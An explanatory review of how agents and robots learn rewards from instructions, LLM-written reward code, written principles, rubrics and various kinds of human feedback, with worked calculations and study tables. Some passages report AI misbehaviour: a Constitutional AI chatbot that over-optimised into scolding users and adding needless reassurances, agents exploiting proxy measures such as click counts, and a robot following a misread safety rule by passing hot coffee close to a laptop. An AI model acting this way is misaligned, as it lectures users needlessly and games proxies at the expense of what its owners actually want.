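An agent that follows a caption copies what people in videos tend to do, whereas a reward model that takes in the instruction lets the agent find its own way to the goal. Leike and colleagues could point to such an experiment. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) had an agent move coloured blocks on a grid according to 990 instructions, such as putting a red circle above a blue square. The reward model's positive examples were pictures of finished arrangements, each paired with its instruction, and its negative examples were pictures of the agent's own attempts. The agent received a reward of 1 whenever the model gave a probability above 50% that the instruction had been fulfilled.

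As the agent improves, more of its attempts are correct, but training still labels them as failures, which makes the reward model worse. To counter this, the researchers discarded the 75 per cent of attempts that the reward model scored highest and used only the rest as negative examples. The agent then succeeded 99.5 per cent of the time.

Writing the goal in words saved less effort than this suggests, because the agent still needed many example pictures. With 8,000 it succeeded only 60 per cent of the time, and the best results took more than 100,000. Like the reward models of 2017, this one started from scratch, so it had to learn what every word meant.

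Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, started from ready-made networks for images and sentences and needed about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 training tasks, plus a large public archive of robot recordings. Their reward model $R$ watches the recording $o$ up to time $t$, reads the instruction $z$ and estimates how far the task has progressed. For a demonstration of length $T$, the penalty is

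$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(R(o_{1:t}, z) - \frac{t}{T}\right)^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(o^{\text{other}}_{1:t}, z)^2$$

In the first part, the target score rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the recording. In the second, the target is 0 when the recording shows a different task. Successful demonstrations contain no failures, so the program creates some by playing recordings backwards. For example, if it plays the first eight seconds of a 12-second coffee delivery and then rewinds three seconds, the cup appears to go back, and the target falls from 8/12 to 5/12.

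For a new task, a person writes the instruction and the robot practises, using the predicted progress as feedback. Zhang and colleagues report that robots learned twice as efficiently this way as with the alternatives in simulation, and that a pretrained policy improved fivefold on a real two-armed robot. A person still had to tell the robot when it had succeeded, because scores for unfamiliar tasks varied too much to set a threshold. The original proposal divided the work in a similar way, with words giving the general direction and a person judging the result at the end.

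But progress here means time elapsed in a successful demonstration, so a delivery that passes close to the laptop gets the same rising targets as one that keeps clear of it, unless the instructions or demonstrations distinguish the two.

General-purpose models don't yet remove the need for such training. Lee and Wagenmaker (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested vision-language models as judges of real robot recordings and found none that did well on all tasks. They also trained a model for this purpose. A real robot learned better from its rewards than from those of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, and came closer to the results achieved with rewards given by people.

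### Having a language model write the reward

A language model can also turn the goal into a program that calculates the reward. For "bring the coffee safely", it might write

$$r = -d_{\text{goal}} - 5\max(0,\; 20 - d_{\text{laptop}}) - 2\,\text{tilt}$$

with both distances in centimetres and the tilt in degrees. Anyone who can read the formula can check it, which is much harder with a neural network.

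The best-known system of this kind, Eureka, gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's source code. GPT-4 wrote reward functions, reinforcement learning trained policies on them, and GPT-4 revised its code using a summary of the training statistics. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) reports that Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average improvement of 52 per cent. Text2Reward, from the same period, also let people comment on the resulting behaviour, and the language model used their comments to revise the code. *Weights or Skills* (2026), a survey of robot learning, reports that Text2Reward's rewards matched or beat expert-written ones on most of 17 tasks.

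These results are impressive, but they are on the opposite kind of problem from BASALT. The 29 tasks came with a measure of success, which made it possible to tell that Eureka had won. Eureka automated the tedious work of finding a reward that trains well for a goal somebody could already score. This kind of search needs such a measure to choose between candidate rewards, and nobody has one for a scenic picture.

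A language model could still write a reward function for the village house, such as one that rewards each block placed. In *BEDD*, a collection of BASALT recordings and judgements, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues use right mouse clicks as a rough sign of how much a player has built. An agent rewarded for those clicks would have no reason to give the house a roof. Milani and colleagues warn against training on such measures because agents can easily exploit them.

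Reward code also needs numerical inputs. A simulator provides $d_{\text{laptop}}$ exactly, but a real robot has to estimate it from camera images. This is one reason Zhang and colleagues chose to learn rewards from video.

Later work has mostly tried to make the search more efficient. Methods like Eureka run full reinforcement learning training for every round of revision. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) proposes a method that revises after a single attempt, though its peak performance is somewhat lower. CARD (2025), as described in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, gives the language model feedback on trajectories so it can improve the code without retraining each time. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) splits a task into short subtasks, such as lifting the cup, crossing the desk and setting it down, and writes a simpler reward for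 each. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) works with teams of agents and gives the language model direct measurements of which actions the current reward favours, so it does not have to infer why training went wrong. These methods still don't give the language model any information about what the owner means by "safely".

### Grading behaviour against written principles

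Some goals are hard to express as a formula but easy to recognise in an example. For these, a language model can judge each output against a written standard.

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used this method to make a chatbot less harmful. They wrote 16 short principles, most of them variations on choosing the less harmful answer. In the first stage of training, the model used randomly drawn principles to criticise and revise its own answers to provocative questions, then learned to imitate the revisions. In the second stage, the model wrote two answers to each question, and an AI judge estimated which one better fitted a given principle. These estimates replaced human choices in training the reward model.

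The judge's uncertainty went into the training too. If it gives answer A a probability of 0.8, and the reward model predicts A with probability 0.73, the penalty is

$$-0.8 \ln 0.73 - 0.2 \ln 0.27 = 0.51$$

which is a weighted mixture of the two penalties the reward model would get for a definite A or a definite B.

The AI judge supplied about 183,000 comparisons for harmlessness, while about 135,000 comparisons for helpfulness still came from people. Human raters found the resulting chatbot less harmful than one trained on human labels for both, and about as helpful. A page of principles therefore replaced human labels in more than half of the comparisons, although the model that applied them had learned from earlier human feedback.

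Training for too long again produced over-optimisation. The chatbot scolded people or added the same reassuring phrases to most of its answers. The researchers reworded some of the principles to discourage this, but someone first had to read the answers and recognise that they were bad.

General principles leave a lot to the judge. A rubric is more specific: it lists what a good answer to one particular question should contain. For *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues had a language model write a rubric for each question, based on a reference answer. In one version of the method, a judge marks every item as met or not, and the reward is

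$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets item $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the item's weight. Applied to the coffee robot, suppose "arrives upright" and "stays 20 centimetres from the laptop" each have a weight of 1, and "arrives within a minute" has 0.3. A fast, upright delivery that brushes past the laptop gets 1.3/2.3, or 0.57.

The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical questions. On HealthBench, a test of health advice, the best rubric method scored up to 31 per cent higher, in relative terms, than training with a judge that gave one overall mark. This is a gain over a vague AI judge, not over human comparisons. The method also depends on good reference answers, so the human knowledge enters earlier in the process. Ye and Benton had much less success putting an expert's criticism into a written grading guide than training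 a judge on it, which suggests that some standards can't be fully written down.

### Asking for more or less of a quality

An owner may find it hard to say in advance how gently the arm should move, but can see at once that it should be gentler. *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, 2023) describes a system that lets people adjust named qualities such as softness of movement or step size.

First, the developers rank sets of recordings by how strongly each one shows a quality, and train a single reward function that takes the desired strength of every quality as an input. Then a user watches the agent and asks for more or less of something. The program changes the inputs, the agent adapts its behaviour, and the user looks again.

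On four simulated tasks with nine qualities in total, users got the behaviour they wanted after about ten rounds, while learning from comparisons took more than ten times as many labels. Most of this difference must come from the first phase, which reduces the problem from learning an unknown reward to setting the levels of a few qualities. With three qualities, ten rounds of "more" and "less" are enough to halve the range of each one three times. The extra information in each answer is too small to explain the difference. A user who asks for one change at a time has seven possible answers, including "that's fine", so each round carries at most 2.8 bits, compared with 1 bit for a comparison.

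However, the count of ten leaves out the developers' rankings. Those are worth the effort when many users share the same system, but hardly would be for one coffee robot. A user also can't adjust a setting that the developers didn't build.

### When the software misreads the words

The obvious objection is that an agent will pursue a misread goal just as effectively as a correct one. Suppose the rule is "keep the cup 20 centimetres from the laptop", and the software measures from the centre of a laptop 35 centimetres wide. The edge is 17.5 centimetres from the centre, so a robot taking the shortest permitted path will carry hot coffee within 2.5 centimetres of the laptop. More training makes this worse, because a better policy takes a shorter path, which runs closer to the limit.

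As in the 2017 system, Leike and colleagues would keep collecting human feedback during training to catch such errors. In the BASALT proposal, Shah and colleagues similarly argue that a stated reward should be treated as possibly flawed evidence about what the designer wants.

That distinction determines whether a few judgements can repair the mistake. Suppose the software gives the centre reading a probability of 90 per cent and the edge reading 10 per cent. The owner compares the robot's tight route with a wider one and prefers the wider one. If the owner answers such questions correctly 80 per cent of the time, each answer like this multiplies the odds of the edge reading by four. Three of them overturn the software's confident misreading, raising the probability of the edge reading from 10 per cent to 31, then 64, then 88.

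If the language model wrote only one formula and the robot treats it as certain, the edge reading has a probability of zero, and no number of answers will raise it. Somebody then has to rewrite the formula, as Text2Reward allows. A misreading that never shows up in the recordings is worse, because the owner has no chance to object to it, for example when the rule is about full cups and every cup so far has been half empty.

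There is some evidence that examples and judgements can fix the meaning of words. In the block-moving experiment, "above" could have meant anywhere higher on the grid. Bahdanau and colleagues decided it meant the square directly above, and the reward model learned this from the pictures alone. At Anthropic, people noticed the chatbot's scolding and changed the principles. But in none of these experiments did researchers deliberately introduce a misread goal and count how many human judgements it took to correct it, which is the evidence the reply needs.

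Judgements are necessary even when the software understands every word. Shah and colleagues imagine that Alice asks her AI assistant to buy a diamond necklace, without realising that she would then be unable to pay her rent. The assistant understands the instruction, but it should still check with her before paying.

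## What does richer feedback cost people, and how reliable is it?

Somebody has to check the agent's work even when its instructions are clear, and checking takes time. If the coffee robot's owner has ten minutes to spare, the best kind of feedback is the one the robot learns most from in that time. A long comment may be as useful as several button presses, but the owner could have made that many presses while writing it.

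### Information per minute

The relevant rate is the information gain divided by the person's time:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{I(G;F)}{t}$$

$I(G;F)$ counts only what the learner manages to extract about the goal, and $t$ includes the time spent watching or reading.

The following figures are illustrative. A choice between two clips takes ten seconds and a comment takes thirty. The owner cares about exactly one of four measurements, and each choice splits the four in half. The percentages show how often the robot gets the right answer, allowing for mistakes by both the person and the software.

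| Feedback | Bits per answer | Answers per minute | Bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| choice, right 80% of the time | 0.28 | 6 | 1.7 |
| comment, right 90% of the time | 1.37 | 2 | 2.7 |
| comment, right 80% of the time | 0.96 | 2 | 1.9 |
| comment, right 50% of the time | 0.21 | 2 | 0.4 |

The comment provides more information per second than pairwise choices if the robot identifies the right concern from it more than about 76 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent, it provides only a quarter as much. The choices are also faster if nobody ever makes a mistake, because two of them are enough to identify the concern and take 20 seconds, while the comment takes 30.

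Comments compare better with the choices when the list of possible concerns is longer. With 64 concerns, a comment that the robot interprets correctly only half the time still provides 2.0 bits, or 4.0 bits a minute, more than twice the rate of the choices. All these rates apply to the first few answers and fall as the robot learns and the owner starts to repeat information it already has.

### How long does a comment take?

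*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), a survey of preference training for language models, reports that people take three times as long to give feedback in words as to state a preference. It credits this figure to Scheurer and colleagues' 2023 study of summaries and cautions that the figure depends on the task.

If a comment took three times as long as a comparison throughout that experiment, the 5,000 comments took as long as 15,000 comparisons would have. Comparisons improved the summaries more per answer than comments did, and the gap looks even larger per minute.

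Other tasks give very different ratios. Marking up chatbot answers took CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators only 9 per cent longer than choosing between them, and comments in Hirota and colleagues' robot study took 11 per cent less time than choices. Chaudhari and colleagues note that annotators may spend a long time choosing between two nearly identical outputs. Written comments can also take no extra time because, as they point out, users of a finished product write to it anyway, whereas few would stop to rank its answers.

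Rating outputs one at a time can be more reliable than choosing between two. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which people judged machine translations, either in pairs or one at a time on a five-point scale. Agreement between raters was 0.51 for the scale and 0.39 for the pairs, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Agreement was lower for the pairs even after the researchers had removed those on which people disagreed most. Two translations that differ by a few words are hard to rank, and rescaling a person's scores can correct for how strict or lenient they are.

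With robots, by contrast, a 2017 study found that people were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. To score consistently, people have to remember how they scored earlier attempts, which is probably harder with movements than with a translation that is either accurate or not.

### Six kinds of feedback from one program

Comparing types of feedback fairly means using the same recordings for all of them. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, did this with a program in place of people. They recorded simulated agents at different stages of training on ten tasks, most of them running and driving. The program knew the true reward and could call on expert agents. It gave 10,000 pieces of feedback of each type, first without errors and then with random errors of increasing size:

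| Type | How the program produced it | Where the errors went |
|---|---|---|
| rating | scored a clip from 1 to 10 by its total reward | into the score |
| comparison | picked the clip with the higher total | into the totals, before picking |
| demonstration | let an expert act from a saved starting point | into the recorded positions and movements |
| correction | paired a clip with an expert's better attempt from the same start | into the totals, before comparing |
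| description | grouped similar moments and gave the group's average reward | into the average |
| comparison of descriptions | picked the group with the higher average | into the averages, before picking |

When the feedback contained no errors, the two kinds of description generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations did best on a swimming task. Other types of feedback matched or beat comparisons on most tasks. But a "description" in this experiment is a number rather than words: the true average reward for a group of very similar moments. No person could state it so exactly, let alone 10,000 times. The result is therefore better evidence for precise scores at individual steps than for the descriptions people would give.

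As errors in the feedback increased, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons drifted furthest from the true reward, while those trained on descriptions were affected least. Reward models trained on demonstrations matched the true reward less closely at the start, but their match declined less. Moderate errors in corrections sometimes improved the trained agent. Metz and colleagues suspect that these errors mostly reversed judgments between nearly equal options, which kept the reward model from relying on tiny differences.

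However, agents did not reliably perform better when their reward model matched the true reward more closely. On a task with a humanoid robot, some reward models that matched the true reward badly still produced nearly expert agents. On the four-legged "Ant" task, reward models that matched it well produced mediocre agents.

The researchers also combined the feedback types by averaging the scores of the six reward models. The average did as well as the best single type on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, but no better than a typical single type on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. In preliminary runs on HalfCheetah, every pair of types without corrections did better than either type alone, while combinations that included corrections did worse.

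A plain average gives the worst reward model as much influence as the best, so adding a feedback type can easily hurt performance. Weighting each model by its confidence did not remove the problem, possibly because the models' uncertainty estimates were inaccurate. The low value of corrections may also be specific to this experiment. The reward model learned only that the expert's attempt was better, not what had changed, so each correction worked as one more comparison.

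### Crowd workers against a program

For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) used people rather than a program to judge recordings of agents. They paid about 100 crowd workers with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics. Their platform accepts comparisons, ratings, boxes drawn around objects, marks at key moments, and separate comparisons on named qualities. They tested only ordinary comparisons on a large scale, with 2,000 pairs per task.

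The workers received written rules and five worked examples, and the researchers discarded labels from anyone whose answers often differed from a small set of expert answers. On a driving task with a left turn, each step raised agreement with the experts, which reached 98 per cent. At that accuracy, a choice between two equally likely options provides 0.86 bits of information.

The rules left little to personal judgement, though. A car that reached the finish beat one that didn't, a car that collided lost, and otherwise the faster car won unless the speeds were nearly equal. The 98 per cent therefore shows that careful instructions and screening can get people to apply a stated standard, but it is little guide to how well they would agree on a matter of taste.

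Yuan and colleagues then trained some agents on the workers' choices and others on the choices of a program that knew the true reward. The first three rows below are averages over nine sets of recordings of running, hopping and walking robots, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert. IQL and TD3BC are two standard algorithms for learning from stored recordings.

| Task and method | Program's choices | Workers' choices |
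|---|---|---|
| IQL, simple reward model | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| TD3BC, simple reward model | 74.8 | 51.9 |
| TD3BC, reward model that considers the whole sequence | 63.3 | 71.8 |
| three driving tasks, success rate | 63% | 71% |
| Breakout, game score | 3.0 | 33.5 |

The second and third rows suggest that simulated annotators can mislead people who develop methods with them. A developer using TD3BC and the program's choices would pick the simple reward model, but the other model scored 20 points higher with the workers' choices. The size of that gap is uncertain because scores varied widely between runs and each set of recordings had only three runs.

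In Breakout, where players knock bricks out of a wall with a ball, feedback from people was much more useful than feedback from a simulated annotator that adds up points. The clips lasted two seconds. If no brick falls in that time, the score gives little information, but a person can probably see whether the paddle is about to reach the ball. People can therefore teach an agent more than a simulated annotator that makes no mistakes by its own standard.

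The platform's richer feedback types were tested only on a small scale. Workers compared clips of a walking robot on five qualities, including speed and how human its walk looked, and the trained agent could then vary these on request. When five people watched three versions of the walk, all five identified the most human-looking one and four identified the least human-looking. In two mazes, marking key moments such as turns raised navigation scores from 59.5 to 131.7 and from 97.1 to 150.6. Neither test included pairwise comparisons made with the same amount of human time, so the results don't show which type of feedback improves an agent more per minute of human effort.

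### Giving people all the controls at once

In *The power of combined modalities in interactive robot learning*, Beierling, Beierling and Vollmer (2025) tested a combination of feedback types with 33 people who had never used the robot. Each person taught a real robot arm to putt a golf ball into a hole, over 40 rounds of two attempts each. One group could only say which attempts they preferred. The other group could also mark an attempt as a model to follow or a mistake to avoid, guide the arm by hand, adjust its speed and how much it experimented, and save an attempt to return to later.

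| | Preferences only | Preferences and six controls |
|---|---|---|
| People | 15 | 18 |
| Median hits in 80 attempts | 5 | 26.5 |
| Average attempts until the first hit | 34.6 | 17.6 |
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.3 | 4.2 |

The difference in hits is large and unlikely to be due to chance. The first hit also came earlier, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The extra controls did more than convey what people wanted, because the speed slider changed the swing after the learning program had planned it. People who could only state preferences apparently could not make this adjustment, and a slow swing may not carry the ball to the hole. A programmer could have set a suitable speed in advance.

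A good demonstration can convey far more than one bit of information, but it provides none if people avoid giving it. Only two people completed a demonstration by hand. Beierling and colleagues suggest that the others found it too much effort, were intimidated by the robot or didn't see the benefit.

The controls people preferred were also not the ones most closely linked to success. They liked marking a model attempt best, but this had no measurable link with success. They ranked the control for experimentation last, yet turning it down was weakly correlated with more hits, as was turning up the speed. The study fixed the number of rounds but not the time, and the researchers did not measure mental effort directly. They asked only how usable each control was, and the ratings were mostly good.

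### Errors that more answers don't fix

Most learning methods treat human errors as random, as in the Boltzmann distribution that Jeon and colleagues use to model choices. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022), a position paper, objects that human feedback varies from person to person, with the situation and over time. The paper contains no experiment, but simple arithmetic shows why its objection matters.

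Suppose the coffee robot's owner picks the better clip 80 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the robot can ask about the same pair nine times, and the majority answer will be right 98 per cent of the time. But if the owner misjudges the same fifth of pairs every time, because the camera hides the gap between cup and laptop, the majority answer will still be right for only 80 per cent of pairs. The robot will also become more confident in its mistakes, since it treats each repeated answer as independent evidence.

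People also become less reliable as they tire. Suppose a robot's owner is 90 per cent reliable at the start of a session and 60 per cent reliable at the end. The information in an evenly split choice falls from 0.53 bits to 0.03. A robot that assumes 75 per cent reliability throughout will multiply the odds by three after every answer. It therefore gives too little weight to the first answers, which should multiply the odds by nine, and too much to the last ones, which should multiply them by only 1.5.

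Some apparent errors in feedback are deliberate. Beierling and colleagues cite earlier work in which people gave a learning robot overly positive ratings to encourage it. In their own group's previous studies, some participants preferred a graceful swing to one that hit the target, despite clear instructions. A program that counts hits would record those answers as mistakes, although they were real preferences.

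Lindner and El-Assady want developers to model such differences, though they admit this would make learning harder. The B-Pref benchmark already simulates people who skip difficult pairs or give too much weight to the end of a clip. But its designers did not base those habits on human data, so a method can do well on the benchmark and still fail with real users. Estimating each person's reliability separately is a more modest step that helped in Ghosal and colleagues' small study, but it would not correct a mistake that someone makes every time.

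Feedback collected outside the laboratory can contain so many errors that a system cannot learn from it. Kreutzer and colleagues report that this happened with user feedback on translations at an online shop.

### Training people to give rewards

If people's answers don't fit the software, a developer can train them to answer differently. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) tried this with 20 novices in *Training People to Reward Robots*. A screen showed the position of a robot's gripper as a dot and its next movement as an arrow, and the participant used a slider to say how much reward the movement deserved. Eight answers were enough to train the robot to reach a point.

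Half of the participants then practised with the ideal answer displayed beside their slider. The exercises changed one thing at a time: first the direction of the movement, then the distance from the target, then the length of the movement. The other half practised without seeing the ideal answers. Afterwards everybody repeated the original task and a second one, reaching a line, for which nobody had any training. The guided group's errors fell as follows:

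| | Trained task | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the rewards people gave | −83% | −64% |
| Error in the robot's path | −89% | −70% (not significant) |

The unguided group did not improve significantly on either task. People clearly carried the skill over to the new task, but the evidence that their robots benefited is weak. The paper's summary presents the 70 per cent figure as an improvement, although a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). Sun and colleagues suggest that several paths were equally good on the second task, which would make path error a poor measure for that task.

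What the participants had to learn was also rather odd. On the first task, the ideal reward was

$$-0.01\,(d^2 + s^2)$$

where $d$ is the gripper's distance from the target and $s$ is the length of the movement, both in millimetres. From 30 millimetres away, a 10-millimetre movement gets −10 whether it goes towards the target or away from it. A 30-millimetre movement straight onto the target gets −18. The formula discourages large movements in order to protect the robot, and it rewards the arrival only at the next step.

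A novice who gives the highest reward for hitting the target understands the task but not the software. Part of the training therefore taught people to express ordinary judgements in the form the program needed. New users would not need that part if the program treated the slider as a judgement of progress, much as Abramson and colleagues treated their annotators' marks. Training like this also requires at least one task for which somebody already knows the ideal rewards.

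### What a simulated annotator can show

A simulated annotator is a good way to test whether software can use a type of feedback at all. It is cheap, and it lets researchers repeat an experiment with only one thing changed. If a reward model can't learn from flawless reasons, for example, the problem is probably in the software.

Gains measured with simulated feedback can be much smaller with real people. In Abi Nader and colleagues' driving tests, adding words to a push reduced the error by 87 per cent with simulated comments but only 21 per cent with people, whose remarks were harder to match to a measurement. Richer feedback is especially prone to this problem because a sentence can have many meanings, rather than the two fixed meanings of a button.

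Adding random errors to simulated feedback does not make it realistic. Metz and colleagues note that their method may understate human error because it rarely reverses an obvious choice, whereas people can press the wrong key or misunderstand the task. An AI model that writes comments makes more varied mistakes, but it doesn't get bored after many recordings as a person might, and its wording may be close to what the learner is set up to interpret.

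Simulations also leave out the time people take to give feedback, since a program can draw a box or write a paragraph as easily as it presses a button. They therefore can't show how much information each kind of feedback provides per minute of a person's time. Researchers could time a few people and add those times to the simulation. They could also fit the simulation's errors to recorded human answers, as Metz and colleagues recommend.

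Data from people give some support to the simulated finding that it helps to choose pairs on which reward models disagree. When Yuan and colleagues gave crowd workers only 100 pairs on each of two tasks, choosing pairs this way instead of at random raised the score from 47 to 64 on one task and from 43 to 63 on the other.

### Costs and errors by type

The times below come from different tasks, so they show what people spent in particular studies and not a ranking.

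| Feedback | Time | Skill needed | Typical error | Tested with real people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pairwise comparison | 3–5 seconds for short clips, about 7 minutes for two long answers | seeing which result is better | missing a difference that is hard to see | yes, on a large scale |
| rating | one item to view per answer | keeping to a steady scale | strict and lenient raters | yes, including for translations |
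| reward sketch | about 51 seconds per short clip | judging progress from moment to moment | different people use different heights | yes, with real robots |
| marked region | boxes add about 19% to the time for a plain label | knowing which parts matter | leaving something important unmarked | yes, but simulated annotators supplied many of the boxes |
| trajectory sketch | about half as long as a physical demonstration | imagining the route in three dimensions | wrong height or distance | yes, in small groups |
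| stated reason | little measurable extra time in a study of 36 people | knowing why one chose | a plausible reason that played no part | yes, but researchers often supplied the goal |
| spoken or typed correction | 11% less than a choice in one robot study | noticing what should change | words that don't match one measurement | yes, in small groups |
| written criticism | reportedly three times as long as a preference | knowing the subject | overlooking a fault or asking for the wrong repair | yes for summaries, but AI critics wrote most of the recent comments |
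| demonstration | about twice as long as drawing a path | doing the task through the robot's controls | clumsy or unsuitable movements | yes, but only 2 of 18 golf teachers completed one |
| goal specification | once per task, plus later checks | foreseeing exceptions | leaving out what seems obvious | seldom, as researchers wrote most of the goals |
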